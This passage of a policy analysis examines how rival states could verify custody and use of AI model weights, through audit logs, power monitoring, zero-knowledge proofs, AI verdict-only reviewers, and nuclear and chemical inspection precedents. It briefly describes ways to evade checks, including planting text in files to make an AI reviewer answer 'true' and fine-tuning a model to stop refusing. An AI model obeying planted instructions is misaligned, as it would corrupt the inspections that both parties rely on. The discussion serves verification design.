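If inspectors check 5 percent of entries at random, the chance that they miss all of *n* false ones is 0.95^*n*.

| False entries | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |
| Any number of unlogged runs | 0% |

The draft uses a rule from cryptography to decide how much checking is enough. A state that wants to avoid detection will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds its expected gain. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. At 64 percent, 1.6 times the gain is enough.

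Random checks therefore deter a state that has to cheat often, but fine-tuning M for a forbidden purpose may take only one run, and so one false entry. Fine-tuning runs are small, however. If State A logged 200 jobs like job 417 in a year, the same 128 chips could repeat them all in 11 days. Inspectors could check every fine-tuning entry and sample only the far more numerous records of ordinary use.

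### Work that never entered the log

A random sample can't include work that State A left out of the log. Inspectors could also miss an unlogged fine-tuning run, because fine-tuning M takes a little over an hour on chips that State A has declared and that inspectors expect to see working. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to taking off from an airport without air traffic control noticing. That comparison may hold for a run that occupies a building for months.

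Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect undeclared training. He put a coil around a GPU's power supply to measure the current and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work, idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even under five strategies for disguising it. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The result is encouraging because Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a determined state could probably defeat this kind of measurement.

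It also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If all 512 chips at Site 2 produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 58 false alarms an hour. They would have to wait for alarms that persisted or came from many chips at once. A 79-minute run on 128 chips would probably produce such alarms.

A worse problem is that the method depends on the operator running only permitted work while the recording is made. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training. Inspectors would need to be sure what the chips were doing while they recorded, perhaps by supplying the work themselves. As with other power readings, inspectors also can't tell from the current what State A is using M for.

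*A system overview* suggests another check that would leave no room for a hidden model. Inspectors fill a machine's entire memory with random numbers, then require it to return some of them by a deadline. A machine that still held M's weights could not also hold all the numbers. The check takes tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it includes the drives. But a machine might fetch the numbers from a neighboring server, and the draft's author knows of no demonstration that the delay would reveal this.

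### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every method that repeats the work has to give some computer the secret data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the general aim as letting one party run agreed code on its private data while the other can be certain that the result is correct without seeing the data. State A would do extra calculations alongside the computation and produce a file that anyone can check. The probability that anyone could produce a valid file for a false claim would be negligible.

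The cost has long been the obstacle. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. It tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

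| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 | 110 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds, without a GPU |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) ("Anthropic created a system for checking which AI model wrote"), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

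Proving a reply still takes 72 times as much computation as generating it, which is too much to do for every reply. State A would need about 37,000 more chips to prove everything that Site 2 could produce with its 512. If inspectors instead picked one reply in a thousand after State A had committed to all of them, 37 extra chips would be enough. The inspectors would then have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 3,000 false replies, and Site 2 can send that many 1,000-token replies in under a second. An analyst who asked M a few dozen forbidden questions would probably not be caught.

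The prototype also has limits that matter for a treaty. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and might leak information about the weights through how long a proof takes. Its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas models normally use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that of 192 replies from the ordinary version, none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. A treaty would have to require State A to run M in whole numbers or accept a check that allows some mismatches.

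FlashProve does not cover training. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and M has about three times as many active weights as Maverick. If the computation needed for a proof rose in proportion, proving job 417 would take about a week on the 128 chips that ran it in 79 minutes. A government could accept that delay for an occasional run, but somebody would first have to build a system that can prove training.

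### An AI that returns only a verdict

Proofs and repeated runs can show that State A did what it declared, but some rules depend on what a text means. If an agreement banned using M to plan attacks on power grids, somebody would have to read the prompts, and a human inspector would remember them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could read them instead and report only the result, much as an information barrier does in nuclear inspections. They think this would be very useful but would need favorable developments in AI.

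*A system overview* describes two early systems that use a language model as an inspector. Hausenloy and Li built one from Anthropic's Claude, which read measurements such as power, memory use and temperature and judged whether chips were training a model or running one. In the Agentic Witnessing protocol, a language model reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error.

An answer chosen from four options reveals at most two bits, but the choice of question matters more than the number of bits. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million. If State B could ask anything, it might ask whether the files mention a particular submarine, then a particular port. The two states would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often State B could ask them.

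The two states would also have to agree on who built the reviewer. State A might fear that a reviewer from State B hides information in its choice between "unsure" and "error". State B might fear that State A has planted text in the files that instructs the reviewer to answer "true". Each state could supply its own reviewer, with a verdict released only when the two agree. This limits what either reviewer can leak but doesn't protect against an attack that works on both.

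The reviewer's standards would also be contentious. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong complains that the classification of an American model as potentially catastrophic relied mostly on standards that US institutions wrote for US products. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a reviewer that applied those standards to Chinese models.

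Errors are a further problem because the draft's system is meant to screen millions of workloads a day. A reviewer that was wrong once in 10,000 workloads would make 100 mistakes per million, and each false accusation would lead either to a dispute or to a request for more of State A's data. The reviewer is therefore better suited to choosing cases for a closer look than to declaring violations.

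### A fine-tuning run on classified data

Suppose State A's navy wants to fine-tune version 2 of M on 100 million tokens of classified sonar reports. This run, job 902, would take about eight minutes on 128 chips at job 417's pace and produce version 3.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that confidential computing can already support private checks of low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale, but that checking extremely sensitive ones would need serious investment in data center security. Job 902 belongs in the second group. The navy would not send the reports to a shared data center and would be unlikely to let State B's computers read them in a sealed room. So the question is what State A could prove if nobody outside its navy, and no foreign machine, ever handled the reports.

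| Claim about job 902 | Can State A prove it without showing the data? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It used no more than 3 × 10^19 FLOP | Yes, as an upper limit | Number of chips, running time and supply current |
| It took place at Site 1 | Yes | Cameras, inspectors and network taps |
| Version 3 descends from version 2 | Yes, if a sealed computer may compare the weights | Similarity of the two sets of weights |
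| Version 3 came from these reports and no other data | Not yet | A zero-knowledge proof of training |
| The navy wanted it for defense | No | None |
| Version 3 has no dangerous new abilities | No | Tests can show only that it has some |

The hash of the weights that the chips loaded would not prove that version 3 was trained from version 2, because State A could load version 2 and then train a different model. But a computer in the sealed room could compare the weights of the two versions and reveal only whether they are related. It would need both sets of weights but none of the reports. State A would still have to guard version 3 closely, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

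A proof of training would also link version 3 to a commitment to the reports. Since job 902 is a tenth the size of job 417, the proof might take about 17 hours on 128 chips under the same assumptions. It would show State B only that State A had used the data it committed to, not what the data was.

No technical method can prove the purpose, because the same reports could teach M to protect a convoy or to hunt the submarines that carry State B's nuclear missiles. An AI reviewer could read the reports and still not know which the navy intended. The evidence would be how sailors later used version 3, and most of that would be classified too.

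State A could let a sealed computer test version 3 with a set of questions and report whether it passed. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, and a model may have abilities that the questions don't bring out. Some tests would themselves reveal secrets, such as whether version 3 can recognize one of State B's submarines by sound, which is among the things the navy most wants to hide. The two states could probably agree only on tests unrelated to the reports, such as a test of whether version 3 helps with biological weapons.

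They might therefore exempt classified data from review, as long as State A proved the size, location and parent model of each run. State A could then call any run classified. A quota of ten exempt runs a year would limit this, but a single eight-minute run might train M to stop refusing a forbidden kind of request.

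## Would defense ministries accept the terms?

Even without reading the navy's sonar reports, State B could learn from the log that State A's navy uses M, when the navy adapted the model, how long that took and where the new version went. Defense ministries guard this kind of information closely. Their consent matters because an agreement that excluded the armed forces would not cover the uses that rivals fear most.

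### What a rival would learn

Knowing which model a navy uses helps a rival prepare against it. If State A also sells access to M, State B's engineers can buy an account and search for inputs that M misreads. If the log shows that the navy's version is derived from the one on sale, they can expect it to make many of the same mistakes.

The dates in the access log may show a rival how long a military takes to adapt to a new countermeasure. Suppose State B's submarines start using a new decoy on 1 June. The log records that State A fine-tuned its model on 9 June and that the new version reached a naval site on 12 June. State B can guess that a new decoy fools State A's navy for about eleven days, and it can save its next decoy for the start of a war. It doesn't need to know the purpose of the run or see any of the data, because it introduced the decoy itself and only has to wait for the response.

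War on the Rocks warns that monitors at a large computing cluster could also learn which facilities do national-security work and how quickly a state can mobilize its chips.

### Los Alamos and the Pentagon

Armed forces and weapons laboratories already run commercial models, and two American cases give some idea of how much outsiders can see.

The first is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that one of the company's o-series models would run on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with two other weapons laboratories. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3. Researchers would use it for work including studies of how plutonium ages and how to guard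 against biological threats.

Neither announcement describes how the weights got there. According to a passage from the news site Vox quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with an armed escort, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that Venado moved to the classified network in August, so the weights may have arrived before the computer was isolated.

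Los Alamos voluntarily named the model, the machine (Venado) and some of the research, and said the machine has 2,560 AI chips. Each chip is roughly as fast as an H100, so anyone can calculate that Venado could produce at most about 25 million tokens a second from a model like M, five times as many as Site 2. Supporters of custody can fairly say that governments sometimes announce information they would refuse to put in a log.

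But the laboratory chose what to announce, and announced it three months after the delivery. Its statement omits whether anyone has fine-tuned o3, how many copies exist and how heavily researchers use it, all of which a custody log would have to cover.

The briefcases would have suited inspectors, who could have checked a seal and a hash when the drives changed hands, without entering a classified building. After that, no outsider could have tracked the weights. OpenAI can monitor its ordinary customers' requests over the internet, but not requests on a classified network that is cut off from the internet. The navy's fine-tuning run, Job 902, would take about 24 seconds on Venado if the work were spread evenly across all its chips.

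In the second case, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed in early 2026 over limits on military use of the company's models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Outsiders learned about the disputed terms because the two sides argued in public, but the argument gave them no way to check what the models were doing on military networks.

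The Pentagon resisted conditions from an American supplier, so it would probably never accept rules on use from an inspectorate with Chinese members. But that dispute is weak evidence about how it would respond to an inspectorate that only counted copies, since that is a different demand.

### Submarine fuel

Nuclear inspections have an established rule for military secrets. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) explains that these inspections cover nuclear material in peaceful activities. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but allows other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore lets a state withdraw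 material from inspection for such a use.

The state must first tell the agency about the activity and make clear that the material will not go into weapons. It must also show that it has not already promised to keep the material for peaceful use. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections stop. During that time, the state reports the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material and any exports of it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree promptly and may negotiate only timing, procedures and reporting. It has no right to approve the military activity or see classified information about it.

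Mayhew traces these limits to the drafting committee. The IAEA's head had proposed that the agency's Board of Governors approve each arrangement. Committee members objected that this would be slow and that no state should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked a use the treaty allowed.

A similar clause for model weights would appeal to State A's navy. The navy could take version 2 of M out of Vault 2, and the inspectorate would record the date, the hash and the number of copies without asking what the copies were for.

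The nuclear clause has a discouraging history, though. No state had concluded an arrangement under it by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Brazil and Australia have been in talks with the IAEA for years, and Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna reported another round in March 2026. South Korea, which hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, held its first technical consultation in October.

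The drafters also failed to keep rivals out of the process. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China's ambassador told the Board in November that all member states should help decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate. China has repeatedly raised Australia's program in the same way. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the British government, speaking also for Australia and the United States, called this political interference in confidential talks. But it also promised that Australia's arrangement would go to the Board for "appropriate action" once Australia and the agency agreed on it.

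Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls the clause a loophole. If inspectors stop watching enriched uranium, they lose continuity of knowledge (an unbroken record of where the material has been), and a state could divert some of it to a weapon.

Nuclear inspectors can at least try to make up for a gap in monitoring after a submarine returns. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency has to find technical ways to check that as much uranium comes back to harbor as left it, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*.

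This check would not work for weights, because the navy could return every drive and still have a copy. Any useful version of paragraph 14 for weights would have to stop the navy from copying them during the withdrawal.

The clause also shows little about how the United States or China would behave. The NPT requires these inspections only for states without nuclear weapons, and it classes both countries as nuclear powers. South Korea also has a strong practical reason to cooperate. An official at its foreign ministry told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. A government that wants to borrow M from State A might accept inspectors for the same reason, but State A already has M and would need a different reason.

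### Plutonium behind a barrier

The United States and Russia once considered showing secret weapons material to international inspectors. After the Cold War, both had plutonium from dismantled warheads and wanted to prove that it would not go back into weapons. But its shape and exact composition were secret because they could help others design a bomb. In 1996 the two governments and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to inspect the plutonium without revealing these secrets. According to IAEA (2001), the two countries had designated the material as released from their defense programs.

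Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) report in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that experts from all three parties started work on the instruments in December 1997. The experts put an information barrier between the measurement and the inspector. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container, and a computer behind the barrier would compare the result with agreed limits. The inspector would learn only whether the container had passed, for example whether it held more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

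The host needed to know that the equipment couldn't leak the measurements, and the inspectors needed to know that nobody had rigged it to pass every container. A computer that checks M's weights in State A's data center raises the same two worries.

The parties never put the Trilateral Initiative's system into practice. Shea, who worked on the project for the IAEA, noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that neither country had yet made a legal commitment. He later recalled that work at the first facilities had made substantial progress and that in 2000 the NPT's members had called for the initiative's completion. After elections brought new leaders to both countries, according to Shea, their administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away." The effort ended in 2002.

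The main lesson for custody is that if the engineering starts only after the leaders agree, different leaders may be in office when the data center is ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a mutually trusted data center would take one to six years, and an American presidential term lasts four. The new leaders would be free to drop the project unless their predecessors had signed something binding.

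Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that people designing a way to verify the dismantling of warheads can build on those six years of work. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the model agreement the parties drafted could still serve as the basis for a real one.

The Initiative resembles custody of a retired model more than custody of one in use. It covered material that the two armed forces had already given up, and inspectors would have learned nothing from it about the warheads still in service.

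### Inspections that the host may manage

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further because it reaches military sites that are still operating. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host has to let the inspectors in, but it may manage their access by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It may also have the inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts in another way.

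Most of this would carry over to a data center. State A could cover the labels on the racks, turn off the screens and let inspectors choose 20 of Site 2's 64 servers. A device would compare the hash of the weights on each chosen server with the declared list and display only "match" or "no match". This would serve the same purpose as the limit on chemical samples, since inspectors would not learn what else the servers held.

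The convention's timetable is a bigger problem. The host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That is tolerable for nerve agents, which can leave traces in soil and on walls. But a link of one gigabit a second can transfer a terabyte in 2.2 hours, and a properly wiped drive keeps no trace of what was on it. Inspectors may watch the exits while they wait, which could stop a truck but not a network transfer. For weights, they would need access within minutes, or equipment already in place recording what happened before they arrived.

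In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so the arrangement has not been tested. The United States, Russia and China all joined, so their defense ministries accepted the terms on paper. They might have felt differently if a rival had ever requested an inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors have spent a great deal of time at military depots, mostly watching governments destroy the weapons. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. As with the Trilateral Initiative, the inspections covered material that the armed forces had decided to give up.

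Nuclear arms treaties are the main exception. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on missiles in service, and the host could cover the warheads first. The two armed forces accepted this because the number of warheads on a missile reveals little about how to defeat it. Knowing which version of a model a navy uses and when it was last fine-tuned could reveal much more.

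### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

Neither government has publicly said it would accept inspectors for military AI. Their statements from September to November 2026 mostly concern notification and general principles.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" but presented the idea as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Washington announced such a channel five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. With notification, each government decides what to reveal.

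China came closest to mentioning inspection before those talks. In a post that named Anthropic, its state television network asked whether the United States should first investigate its own companies and subject them to third-party audits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that observers widely took the post as a signal of China's conditions. The demand did not cover Chinese companies or either country's armed forces.

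The think tank argues that American law already partly meets that demand, since Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028. But it also notes that the Trump administration keeps secret its framework for reviewing American companies' models before release. A government that won't publish those rules at home would find it awkward to open its military data centers to a rival. Even the think tank's own proposals for the talks leave out inspections, though they include an emergency hotline and a shared definition of a genuine security threat.

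Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." The quotation in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* uses "SI", the administration's preferred term for superintelligence.

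VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the promise. China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the state news agency's version, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

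Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear, according to Centrum.cz, whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every attack. Custody of weights would not help much with this promise. The log could show that M was running at Site 2, but not whether an officer had read its recommendation before ordering a strike. To check that, inspectors would need records from command posts, which armed forces would protect even more closely than their data centers.

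Trump's other remarks are mixed. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" after the meeting, but also said that "whoever wins SI wins." VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and he might well describe an international inspectorate that way. Frudd also reports that the Pentagon plans a new command for autonomous warfare.

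The silence on inspection doesn't prove that either side would refuse it, because governments usually settle what to limit before they argue about who may check. But leaders who did not put a one-sentence promise in writing are far from letting each other's inspectors seal a vault.

### Four designs

Custody agreements could differ in how much information the armed forces must disclose. The last column below is a judgment based on the precedents, since no government has commented on any of these designs.

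| Design | What the inspectorate learns | What it misses | Who might sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Every load, copy, run and deployment, with its stated purpose | False purposes and copies outside the log | Close allies, and states that borrow a model |
| Logging without purpose | Where each copy is, and the time and size of each run | Whether a use breaks the rules | Rivals, for civilian sites |
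| National custody under seals | Whether each sealed copy is still in place | Everything about models in use | The United States and China, for models that they don't use |
| Military exemption with recorded withdrawals | Which versions the armed forces took, when, and how many copies | Everything that happens to those copies afterwards | Most armed forces, if rivals tolerate the gap |

**Full logging** would record a purpose for every request to load the weights, as in the sample log for M. It would support rules on use better than the other designs, because an inspector could compare the stated purpose with the size and timing of the job. But a navy planning a forbidden use would state a permitted one, and no technical check can prove a purpose. Full logging would therefore do little to catch false entries, even though navies that filled in the log truthfully would reveal how they use the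 weights.

International custody would suit a group of allies who own a model together, like the founders in MacAskill's proposal, because they already share some military secrets. It would also suit a state that borrows a model, since the lender could insist on it, as Washington does with South Korea's submarine fuel. Two rivals with their own models are very unlikely to accept it for military work.

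**Logging without purpose.** Leaving the purpose out of the log removes the most obviously sensitive field, but State B could still work out that its decoy had lasted eleven days. If State A published its entries a year late, the log would no longer warn of an operation in preparation, but it would still show the eleven days between the decoy and the new version. State A could hide its pace by fine-tuning M on a fixed schedule, whether or not it had anything new to train it on, but a navy that waited for the next scheduled run would adapt more slowly to a new decoy.

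Rivals could accept this design for data centers that serve ordinary customers, where the log would reveal commercial secrets but few military ones. State A could then keep its military work at other sites, and the agreement would need a separate rule for those.

**National custody under seals.** Each state would keep its own weights in its own vaults. Inspectors would seal the drives, record the hashes and return periodically to check the seals. They would learn almost nothing about the state's armed forces by doing so.

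A sealed vault is the design the United States and China could most plausibly agree to, because it resembles what they or their predecessors have accepted before. It would work for a retired model, or for a new one that both governments considered too dangerous to run. But State B would still wonder whether State A had copied the model before it was sealed, and State A would have little reason to put its best model in the vault, since it couldn't use the model while it was there.

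Under a military exemption with recorded withdrawals, the weights would start in sealed custody, and the armed forces could take them out by recording the version, the date and the number of copies. The inspectorate would have no right to ask why. A ministry would find this easier to accept than any design that kept monitoring the model in military use. Critics would raise Rauf's objection that inspectors stop watching just when the risk begins.

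The exemption could be much stronger if the withdrawn weights ran only on particular chips. Before each withdrawal, State A would encrypt M for a list of chips in sealed servers, and the inspectorate would record their serial numbers. The navy could take the chips anywhere. When they came back, inspectors would count them and check the seals at a depot, much as Grossi hopes to do with uranium. A missing server or a broken seal could mean that someone had copied the weights, though inspectors might discover it months too late to prevent the copying.

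The approach has a nuclear counterpart in the monitoring of submarine fuel. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's inspections, told VOA's *핵잠 속 핵물질, 어떻게 검증하나* ("How to verify the nuclear material in nuclear submarines") that inspectors could check the fuel before loading, seal and monitor the reactor during use, and be present when the state dismantles the submarine. He recommends at least two independent measures on every route by which material could leave, preferably using different technologies. If each measure missed one theft in ten, and the failures were independent, both would miss the same theft one time in a hundred.

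For weights, the two measures might be the lock on the chips and the seal on the server. They would not be fully independent, because State A's best laboratory could attack both in the same building. The enclaves sold today are too easy for a host to break, so this version of the exemption would have to wait for better hardware.

The agreement could also cap how many chips the armed forces may withdraw. A ceiling of 1,000 H100s would limit them to about 10 million tokens a second from M. That would restrict large-scale uses, such as analyzing every intercepted phone call in a country, but it would not prevent a small team from planning an attack on a power grid. A published ceiling would reveal less than an exact count, because State B would not know how much of the allowance State A was using.

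State B would have to decide whether this was better than nothing. If State A's navy withdrew M the day after it entered the vault, the copies still under seal would be of a model already in service. But State B would know the withdrawal date and the version, which it could otherwise have learned only by spying. It would also have the right to withdraw its own models on the same terms, which its defense ministry might value more than anything in the record.
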